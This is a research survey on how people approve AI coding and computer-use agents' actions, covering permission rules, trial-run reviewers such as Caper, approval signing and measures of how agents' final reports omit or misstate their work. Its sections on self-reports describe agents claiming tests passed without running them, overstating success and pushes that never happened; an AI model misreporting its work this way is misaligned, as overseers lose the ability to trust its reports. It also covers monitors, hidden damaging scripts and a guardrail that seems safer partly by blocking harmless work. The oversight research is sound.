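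The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group prompted for every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

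People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving the decision for later, and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that touched private information was excessive, so "never" would have blocked only excessive actions there, though people couldn't know this when they wrote the rule. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" instead.

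All three groups saw the same plain-language description of each action, so the display doesn't explain the result. Selection doesn't explain it well either. If people with strong objections chose "never", the prompts would go to more willing people, who would approve more often. But the automatic refusals also counted as blocked actions, and the rule-writers still blocked fewer actions in total. Yan's data aren't enough to identify the cause. Perhaps writing a rule makes people feel they have already been careful.

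Approving an excessive action doesn't necessarily mean that a person failed to understand it. The experiment counted an action as excessive if it went beyond the assigned task, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The assistant asked 31 rule-writers about calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed, but that approval is not very worrying. The experiment also used no real money or data. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

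Participants in all three groups reported high control. The rule-writers let more through than the others but did not report reliably less control.

### What researchers have proposed instead

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions vary between users. They sorted the systems by how users state rules, how the system converts those rules into a form software can apply, and how it catches violations. Six let people write rules in ordinary language. Five ask for no rules and instead predict them from the user's request or other context. Only three depend on a person to judge actions as the agent works, whereas four of the five commercial products did so at least some of the time.

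In four of the systems, users write rules in ordinary language and a model translates them into the rules the software applies. This makes rules easy to write, but the translation is another point where the applied rule can differ from what the user meant. Someone might type "never share my personal details" thinking of their address, while the translated rule covers only passwords and bank details. Unless the system shows the translation, the user doesn't know what they authorized.

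The researchers wanted systems that require little effort from users, have rules with a formal basis, and enforce those rules without depending on a model's judgement. None of the 21 systems fully did this. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial products were better at this, despite the trouble with Claude Cowork. Their main weakness was that users who didn't want constant prompts could often only switch to an automated reviewer, with little information about its decisions and sometimes little control over them.

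### What developers read and what they want

*Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. When reading a request, 31.8 percent check which file it names, and 25.2 percent focus on the command or title. The title of Claude Code's shell prompt is "Bash command", so someone who reads only the title doesn't learn which command the agent wants to run.

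Of the people surveyed, 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Some 61.7 percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never let an agent act as the computer's administrator, but only 23.4 percent would never allow deletion. Focusing on requests that look dangerous is reasonable when attention is limited, but it doesn't help when the danger is hidden, such as when `make clean` deletes source code.

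In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions closely. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The share who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

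Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70 percent versus 43 percent). The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. It seems unlikely that knowing about incidents makes people careless, and a survey can't establish that it does. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought is also sensible. Still, these results give little support to the idea that warning developers about the risks will make them read prompts.

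Inspecting diffs was a partial exception, since developers who did so were less likely to approve without scrutiny four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain why code gets more attention. Developers discussed reviewing finished code more than any other form of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave agents small tasks, so there was often little to watch. Many relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, and some trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to catch a mistake. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers,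 so other workplaces may differ.

Developers ask for fairly consistent things. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9 percent wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, 56.1 percent finer control over permissions, and 45.8 percent a way to see what the agent had accessed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. Of 175 answers, 66 percent mentioned reliability, 35 percent seeing what the agent does and why, 34 percent limits on what it can do, and 19 percent being able to contain or undo mistakes.

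A record helps only after the action has run. To help approvers decide, Wu, Wermke and colleagues propose that agents preview which files or resources an action will touch and what it will change. They present the benefit as a hypothesis for others to test. Software can generate this preview directly from a file edit, but for a shell command it first has to work out what the command will do.

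## How much of an action's effect can be read from the action itself?

The command `make clean && make` deletes only old build files in one project and source code in another, but the approval prompt shows the same text for both. An approver who knows only that text, however carefully they read it, has to give the same answer both times, and one of those answers will be wrong.

Opening the Makefile, where the project defines "clean", might help. But a Makefile can call a script, which can call another script or a compiled program that hardly anyone can read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and identified uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 of them. Some prompts showed long commands that were hard to interpret, but short commands could be just as opaque. A request to run `python3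 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

Sometimes a command shows what an action will do but not how much it matters. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database can be routine during development and catastrophic on a live system.

The most direct way to find out what a shell command would do is to run it somewhere safe.

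### Running the command before deciding

Caper, an automated reviewer that Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026, observes a command's effects by running it. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network connection. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command there with a time limit, but doesn't let the agent use the output yet. Meanwhile, a tracing program records which processes start, which files they open or change, which connections they attempt and what text they print.

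Caper filters out routine accesses, such as loading standard libraries and checking the language settings, and builds a short report from the rest. It finds lasting changes by comparing the project's files before and after the run, and for small text files it includes the lines that changed. It lists attempted connections with their destinations. It also lists any reads of password files or private keys, even if nothing more was done with the contents. If a process read a file and later printed or sent something, Caper names the file as a possible source.

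The report has a target size of 4 kilobytes and a limit of 8, and it includes a count of the events that Caper left out. On one set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace.

A language model then reads the report, the user's request, the conversation so far and the command. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and releases the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, and the agent can try something else.

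In one test, the model blocked the agent from running `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a project script whose name suggests a harmless check of the software the project depends on. The trial run showed that the script read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and tried to contact three network addresses. It changed no files, so a list of file changes would have been empty.

### Tests with safe twins

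Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. In the first, SABER by Hu and colleagues, an agent receives a reasonable request in a realistic project. Harm can come from malicious instructions in the project's files, from the agent's own bad choices, or from a request that is dangerous in that environment. Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell.

The researchers built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. Each request asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also damages an unrelated file. For example, a user asks the agent to copy a project to a staging folder, and the tool copies it but also replaces a source file with a one-line comment. The damaging code is in a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a longer chain of scripts or a compiled program. The benchmark has 102 of these dangerous tasks.

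Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code does no damage. A reviewer that refused everything would prevent all the harm but also block every safe twin.

| Reviewer | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Five systems that judge text (range) | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
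| YoloFS, which shows the agent its file changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | Never blocks |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper did best on both benchmarks. The systems that judge text could not reliably tell a dangerous task from its safe counterpart, and they mostly blocked both or neither. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8 percent of the harmful commands and the same percentage of the corresponding safe ones.

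Claude Code's auto mode was among these five systems. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on SABER. But they ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used an agent from another company, so the auto mode Anthropic's customers use may perform differently.

The comparison is also a little unfair to YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues designed to hold an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user accepts or rejects them. Wu and colleagues scored the files before this review, so a careful user might still have rejected some of the damage. But staging can't undo a disclosure, such as a password sent off the computer. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason YoloFS did slightly worse on SABER than having no reviewer.

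They also corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding that the rules counted some harmless commands as harmful. This change could have favored Caper, but Caper also led under the original rules, with 9.0 percent harmful outcomes against at least 16.0 percent for the others. It did slightly worse than auto mode on the SABER tasks about destroying data, where 14.3 percent ended in harm with Caper and 13.0 percent with auto mode.

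### Predicted and observed effects

Asking a model what a command will probably do is simpler than setting up a trial run. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on YoloFS-Ext. A model read the command, followed its file references up to three levels deep, and predicted its effects. The same reviewer then decided with the conversation alone, with the conversation and the prediction, or with the conversation and the observed effects.

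| What the reviewer had | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations did, although the difference between 3.9 and 7.8 percent is only four tasks. But a reviewer with predictions still blocked most of the safe twins, and an approver who had to refuse that much harmless work would soon stop using the agent. Wu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the uncertainty left by a prediction. The model couldn't read compiled programs, and the reviewer blocked every safe twin that used one. The reviewer also blocked 46 percent of the safe twins whose tool was a plain script, so unreadable code explains only part of the problem.

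The observations had to be specific. Without the changed lines, a reviewer could see that a file had changed size but not that a comment had replaced the code. Harmful outcomes rose from 3 to 10 in the overwriting tasks but hardly changed in the deletion tasks.

An agent that works on other people's websites often has to predict what its actions will do, because it can't test them first on a copy of the site, such as a bank's. *SafePred* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of a computer-use agent's actions. Freely available models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for a serious risk. Training a small model on a stronger model's predictions helped considerably.

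Predictions also get worse further ahead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could forecast risks in recorded agent sessions, up to six actions ahead. Several models missed many more risky actions after the first step, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the risky ones.

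Zhao and colleagues also found that a safer outcome doesn't prove that a prediction was informative. With one model, letting predictions block actions raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, the score rose by another 3.5 points but task completion fell by 10.5, so the agent was safer partly because it got less done. Safe twins therefore help distinguish a well-informed reviewer from one who is merely reluctant to approve.

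### Available evidence and human understanding

Wu and colleagues tested Caper with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the reviewer and had no human approvers. The results therefore show how much useful evidence a trial run can supply, but they don't directly measure human understanding. A model processes the whole report every time, whereas a person on the fifteenth prompt of the morning may not.

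Even models made different decisions from the same evidence. When a weaker model received the observed effects, the share of safe twins it blocked fell from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. The model allowed more commands overall, including some whose damage was in the report. In the terms used for people, the report reduced the display gap, but the model still had a large comprehension gap.

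The stronger model did surprisingly well without seeing the user's request or the conversation. Given only the command and its observed effects, it allowed harm in 1.0 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. This is probably because the tool in this benchmark damages a file unrelated to the job, which looks wrong whatever the user asked for. The request matters more in ordinary work.

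### What a trial run cannot show

A trial run reveals only effects that happen inside the copy before the trial ends. Caper can report that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done in response. A command that can't download something it needs may also stop before its later effects appear. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording program that returns placeholder answers, but the command may behave differently with a placeholder than with the real answer.

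The copy also has to include everything the agent can reach. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42 percent of the harm extended beyond the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets, so a trial limited to that folder would have missed it.

A trial may not show effects that come later. A command can change a file that does nothing until the computer next starts, or install a program that behaves differently at the end of the month. The trial would show the changed or new file, but the approver would have to work out what it will do later. A program whose behaviour depends on chance or on its surroundings may also do something different the next time it runs.

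Other people's reactions are even harder to predict from the action. A simulation can show the exact email that would go to a client, but not whether the client will be offended and cancel the contract. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agents, gives the example of software that publishes students' grades and notes that an operating system can't check whether a grade is correct. The slides recommend that a person approve the exact action whenever an agent sends email, publishes grades or releases software.

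### Effects that depend on earlier steps

In the invoice example, a trial of the last step would show report.csv going to the correct recipient, but not that the agent had filled it with the raw rows the user had ruled out. Hossain and colleagues call such a violation cumulative, because a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the action and its arguments.

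Caper covers part of this problem. It links a file that a process reads to anything the same process later sends, and its reviewer sees the conversation history. But if one command copies the data and another sends it, the reviewer has to make the connection itself.

Software can keep track of the connection instead. Hossain and colleagues, who also tested an interface that shows such links to people, built a monitor that records where each file came from. Each new file the agent writes inherits the history of everything that went into it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices even under a new name. In scripted tests, the monitor caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. The method is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits a sensitive history even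 if it contains nothing sensitive, but the full monitor raised only five false alerts in 120 harmless cases.

Checking each step separately doesn't ensure that the whole task is safe. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of their safeguard that ran each proposed action in a sandbox. Its safety score was 84.7, about the same as that of the version that used predictions, and violations still occurred later in the sessions.

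Steps that are each allowed can also have a cumulative effect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that books a restaurant and gives the user's address to a provider. If an attempt fails, the agent may try elsewhere, and each attempt can expose different data to a different company. A user might approve any one of these disclosures but object to their combined effect.

European payment law handles a similar problem with a running limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip the full identity check for an online payment of up to €30, but only while such payments since the last check total no more than €100, or number no more than five. Money is easy to add up, but to set such a limit for an agent that discloses a phone number in one action and a travel date in another, somebody would first have to decide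 what to count.

### Tying the approval to what was displayed

An accurate prompt is of little use if the software then does something else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that some agent products have executed something other than what the user approved.

The payment regulation has a rule against this, called dynamic linking. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A customer who approves €40 to a plumber has therefore not approved €400 to the plumber or €40 to anyone else. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees, so the rule doesn't appear to fix how much each payee receives.

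The regulation's introductory text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) doesn't require a particular technology and mentions digital signatures as one possibility. To sign an action, software first computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the action's text changes. The approver's device signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent later presents a different action, the digests don't match and the software refuses to run it.

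UT Austin's slides apply the idea to agents. In one example, a person approves publishing a make-up quiz. The approval covers the course, the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. It expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before publishing, the software checks that the action matches the one approved and that the circumstances the person relied on haven't changed.

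A valid signature doesn't show that the person saw the right text. A phone can sign a digest, which people can't read, without displaying the action it stands for. Designers of readable transaction signing therefore try to ensure that "what you see is what you sign". In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a separate computer that the agent can't control receives the exact tool call and generates the approval card from it. The agent's own explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted. The user's phone signs the digest of the call, and the separate computer runs only the stored call. The card has to show all the arguments. A payee and an amount describe a bank transfer fairly well, but a card limited to those fields would omit an email's attachment. Kodathala and colleagues tested the design with simulated approvers and language models and have no data on people.

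Binding an approval to a command is also weaker than binding it to an effect. A signature on `make clean && make` covers only the text of the command, so someone could still change the Makefile before the command runs. To prevent this, the signed text would have to include digests of the Makefile and every script it calls. Caper avoids this problem for local files because it keeps the result of the run the reviewer examined.

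### Measuring how much the prompt shows

Harmful outcomes depend on the reviewer as well as the evidence, so they don't measure the prompt alone. A simple measure of the prompt is *effect coverage*, the share of an action's real effects that the prompt shows, weighted by severity:

effect coverage = total weight of the effects shown ÷ total weight of all real effects

Suppose `git clean -fdx` would have four effects in the user's project, and the user weights each one by how much the loss would matter. Prompt A lists the first three items the command would delete and cuts off the rest. Prompt B names only the most serious loss.

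| Effect | Weight | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes temporary files | 1 | Shown | Not shown |
| Deletes the build folder | 1 | Shown | Not shown |
| Deletes the password file | 8 | Shown | Not shown |
| Deletes the test database | 40 | Not shown | Shown |
| **Effect coverage** | **50** | **10 ÷ 50 = 20%** | **40 ÷ 50 = 80%** |

Prompt A shows three of the four effects but scores 20 percent, because it omits the week's work. The prompt the user actually saw named no files, so its coverage was zero. A generous scorer might say the command implies the loss of the temporary files and the build folder, which would raise the score to 2 ÷ 50, or 4 percent.

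The weights are a matter of judgement and can change the result completely. If the database were worthless to this user, its weight would be zero and Prompt A would score 100 percent. An investigator should therefore get the weights from the user, or at least report how much the score varies under different reasonable weights. The weights also have to be set before anyone sees the prompts, since it is tempting to decide afterwards that whatever the prompt left out wasn't important.

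A prompt could also score 100 percent by listing every conceivable disaster, which would make it nearly useless, so the score should be reported with the share of displayed effects that were real. For cumulative effects, a prompt that reads "send report.csv" should get no credit for showing that raw invoice rows will leave the company unless it also states what the file contains.

The hardest part is listing the action's real effects. A trial run reveals most of the local ones, and a record of what happened after execution can add others. If the investigator misses a serious effect, it is left out of the calculation, which usually makes the prompt look better than it was.

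## How much is lost when an agent summarises its own work?

Effect coverage describes one action, but people often approve an action because of the agent's account of what it has already done. Someone who comes back to a coding agent after an hour might find the message "The bug is fixed and all tests pass", followed by a request to publish the new version. The prompt may show the publishing command in full, but whether to approve it depends on the work done in that hour, which most people know only from the agent's message. The same is true of a developer who merges a pull request (a proposal to add changes to shared code) after reading the agent's description, or a user who accepts a finished batch of edits.

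The harness's log of tool calls offers an independent check on an agent's summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the logs in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and most come from Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims about the agent's actions.

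### Plan, log and report

The researchers took three records from each session: the plan (steps the agent announced along the way), the log, and the self-report (the agent's last message). A language model split the plans and self-reports into separate steps and claims. The researchers then sorted everything into six types of action, including reading, writing, executing commands and using the network.

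*Omission* is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

*Recoverability* is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. A model reads the report and lists the types of action it implies. Precision is the share of this list that matches the log, recall is the share of the log that the list covers, and the score combines them:

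F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The other two measures use the longest common subsequence, or LCS. This is the length of the longest series of action types that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Divergence* is how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

*Repair* is positive if the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

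repair = (LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)) ÷ number of claims

Suppose the user with the untidy project now makes a backup every night and again asks the agent to tidy up. The agent plans to read the code, download a newer library, remove unused code and start the application. It then takes ten actions and reports, "I removed unused code and leftover files, and the application starts."

| | Action | Type | In the report? | Weight (used later) |
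|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folder | Read | No | 0 |
| 2 | Opens the main program | Read | No | 0 |
| 3 | Searches for unused code | Read | No | 0 |
| 4 | Removes unused code | Write | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | Edits the settings | Write | No | 1 |
| 6 | Deletes untracked files, including the test database | Execute | Yes | 40 |
| 7 | Starts the application, which fails | Execute | No | 3 |
| 8 | Creates an empty database | Write | No | 4 |
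| 9 | Starts the application, which works | Execute | Yes | 1 |
| 10 | Lists the changed files | Read | No | 0 |

The report mentions three of the ten actions, so omission is 0.7. A model that reads the report would list one write action and two execute actions. All three match the log, so precision is 1, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.46. Three of the four planned steps appear in the log in order, but the download never happened, so divergence is 0.25.

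The report shares two steps with the plan and three with the log, so its repair score is (2 − 3) ÷ 3 = −0.33. If the agent had instead reported "I updated the library and removed unused code, and the application starts", it would have been describing the plan, including the part it dropped. That report would share three steps with the plan and two with the log, for a repair score of +0.33.

### What the sessions showed

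On average, reports referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in the log. The mean recoverability score was 0.20. Neither figure depended much on how the session turned out. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan over the log. But repair scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports matched the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to shift towards the plan when agents abandoned it. This would be a problem for approvers, who most need an accurate account when the agent has changed course.

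Part of that correlation is built into the formulas, though. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence multiplied by the number of planned steps and divided by the number of claims. This ceiling rises with divergence even if the reports are random. But a higher ceiling doesn't force repair to be positive, and repair did become positive when divergence was high, so there is still some evidence of drift. Swapping reports between similar sessions and recalculating the correlation would show how strong that evidence is.

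The first two results also depend heavily on the length of the reports. The method matches each claim to at most one action, even a claim like "I updated all twelve forms", so four claims about 59 actions can't bring omission below 0.93. The median was 0.95. A reader who correctly lists four of 59 actions gets an F1 of 0.13, and the median score was 0.14. The log also covers the whole session, while the report is only the last message, and a developer who made five requests may have read four earlier reports. The "one action in eleven" figure therefore reflects the brevity of final messages more than any concealment.

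### Claims without support

A report can also be wrong about what it does mention. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to an action, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported it. By this method, 35.3 percent of claims were unsupported. To test the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
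|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6 percent. Given how often each answered "supported", chance alone would produce agreement on 45.5 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the possible improvement:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the model failed the test. The researchers report the 35.3 percent but draw no conclusion from it. They call it a lower bound because the model mostly erred in the agent's favour, but even that is uncertain because the test didn't cover the claims that rules had matched. The hand check found 64 percent of its 99 claims unsupported, but this figure can't replace the 35.3 percent, because the researchers chose those claims to cover the model's different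 verdicts and the sample is therefore unrepresentative.

One report stated "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run a test. Another claimed to have pushed changes to the shared repository, though the log contained no push. A third announced a new pull request that the agent had not created in that session. The type-based measures would miss the first error, because searching a test file from the command line and running the test both count as "execute".

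### How often are reports wrong?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of them. This does not confirm the 35.3 percent figure, which is a share of claims rather than of reports.

They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success. Often the agent had done real work that didn't support its conclusion. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong place. If an approver had asked for evidence, both agents would have had real test results to show.

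In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 problems that developers raised during 20,574 sessions. Of these, 22.6 percent involved an inaccurate report from the agent. That share rose in the period to April 2026, even as problems overall became less frequent. Most conversations didn't show whether the problem was resolved, but in 91.5 percent of those that did, the agent corrected it only after the developer objected. These figures don't measure how often reports are wrong, because they include only errors that a developer noticed and complained about. They leave out the errors nobody noticed, which matter most for consent.

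Simulated tasks avoid this difficulty, because a program can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by models from late 2025 and early 2026. When agents failed at airline or retail tasks, they claimed success almost half of the time. When they failed at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome, they claimed success 3 percent of the time. Because most tasks succeeded, only about 6 percent of all conversations contained a false claim of success. An approver who sees "done" is therefore usually right to believe it, but can't tell from the wording which claims are false.

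Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building or improving other agents, found nine unsupported final reports, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7 percent of 23,247 pull requests. But its automatic score caught just 55 percent of the mismatches that people had identified in a validation sample. The score compared descriptions only with the code changes, so it couldn't show whether an agent had run the tests it claimed to. In the mismatched descriptions that the researchers examined by hand, the most common fault was describing a change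 that the agent hadn't made.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally resembled their changes, slightly more than people's did, but similar wording is weak evidence of accuracy. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits (saved sets of changes) better than people did, but people were better at summarizing a whole pull request. A person who approves a merge usually depends on the pull request summary.

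### What a good summary leaves out

Most omissions are harmless. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers reviewed 1,177 steps from 96 web tasks and judged that only 25 percent were needed to verify the agent's answer. The others included scrolling, loading home pages and failed searches. A summary that kept exactly the needed steps would have an omission rate of 0.75.

Weighting each action by severity improves the measure. In the ten-action example, the weights total 50 and the actions missing from the report account for 8. Weighted omission is therefore 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16, down from 0.7 without weights, which makes the report look fairly good.

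The report gets credit for action 6 because it mentions "leftover files", but it doesn't tell the user that the database is gone. If the investigator assigns the weight of 40 to the loss of the database instead of the deletion command, the report has omitted 48 of the 50 points and its score is 0.96. Severity weights help only if the investigator applies them to effects, as effect coverage does.

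Averages over all actions also hide rare but important ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 hard-to-reverse commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, which made up 0.3 percent of the total. Whether reports mentioned all of these commands or none would change the overall share of actions mentioned by only 0.3 percentage points.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which the agent claims that tests passed without running any, runs a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and then reports almost nothing. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did. The samples are tiny, but these are omissions that a user would mind.

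### Would the reader decide differently?

Suppose the agent that tidied the project now asks to replace last night's backup with a copy of the tidy version. Someone who has read only the report will probably agree. Someone who has read the log will refuse, because the backup holds the last copy of the database. This difference is the loss that matters for consent, and a simple measure of it is

decision loss = cases where the report leads to a different answer from the log ÷ all cases

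The report and the log would have to go to different people, since nobody can forget the log once they have read it. Two readers of the same log will sometimes disagree too, so an investigator would need to measure and allow for that disagreement. The investigator would also have to compare decisions case by case, because a wrong approval and a wrong refusal caused by the report could cancel out in the overall approval rates. The investigator could then weight each case by how much harm a wrong decision would do.

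People also miss things when reading logs (a later section covers this), so the reference answer should come from someone who has plenty of time and knows the real effects. By this measure, the summary in the example can omit the four reads without harm, but omitting the word "database" leads to the loss of the backup.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to measuring this loss, with models in place of people. Agents worked on 37 software bugs in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model wrote questions about facts in the full record, such as failures, decisions and risks. Separate runs of the model then answered the questions using either the full record or all the agent's reports up to that point.

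| What the reader had | Correct answers, all 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

Some of the lost information was important. On a sample of questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, answers based on the reports scored 55.3 percent, while answers based on the full record scored 91.4 percent. In one session, the agent found that its fix could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then visited from another device. Its reports never explained this, although anyone deciding whether to merge the fix would want to know.

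For more than half of the lost information, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer the question, as with the "leftover files" in the example. Adding the supporting detail helped readers, but adding only a mention of a missing fact didn't. Some of the loss was not due to length, since accuracy on a subset of the questions rose from 67.2 to 75.5 percent when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length.

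Xu and colleagues also tested decisions directly, though only in simulation. A model acting as supervisor changed its next instruction 18.9 percentage points more often when given a fact it was missing than when given one it already had. There was less evidence that the new instructions used the missing fact.

The figures may not apply to people, since models wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. A person is also unlikely to score 92.7 percent from a log, because the model read the entire record, including the agent's private reasoning. The agents themselves answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly when asked. An approver could learn a great deal by asking "What did you delete?", but they would have to suspect a deletion to ask.

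### Linking each claim to its evidence

Several research tools are designed to make agents' reports easier to check. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and draws a graph of the session. A reviewer can follow a link from a claim to the file or test result that supports it, and open the original record. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes similar links for research. If an agent overstated an accuracy gain as 4.2 points, the claim would be linked to the experiment's log, where a reviewer could find the smaller figure. *TRACER* (2026) has the agent name its evidence for each sentence as it writes, so nobody has to reconstruct the connection later.

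A link shows where to look, but the evidence there may not support the claim. For example, "All tests pass" could link to a command that only searched the test files. In LEDGER, ordinary software extracts the records from the session, but a model decides which records support which claims. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the model's layer as an interpretation. The model in the SWE-chat study did little better than chance at this kind of judgement.

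Newer models with better instructions can find unfaithful claims fairly well. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find such claims, and it caught 59.7 percent of those that people had identified. When they told it which kinds of error to look for and had it compare each claim with the record, it caught 87.0 percent, so a reviewer who relied on it would still miss about one in eight. Of the claims it flagged, 90.9 percent were unfaithful.

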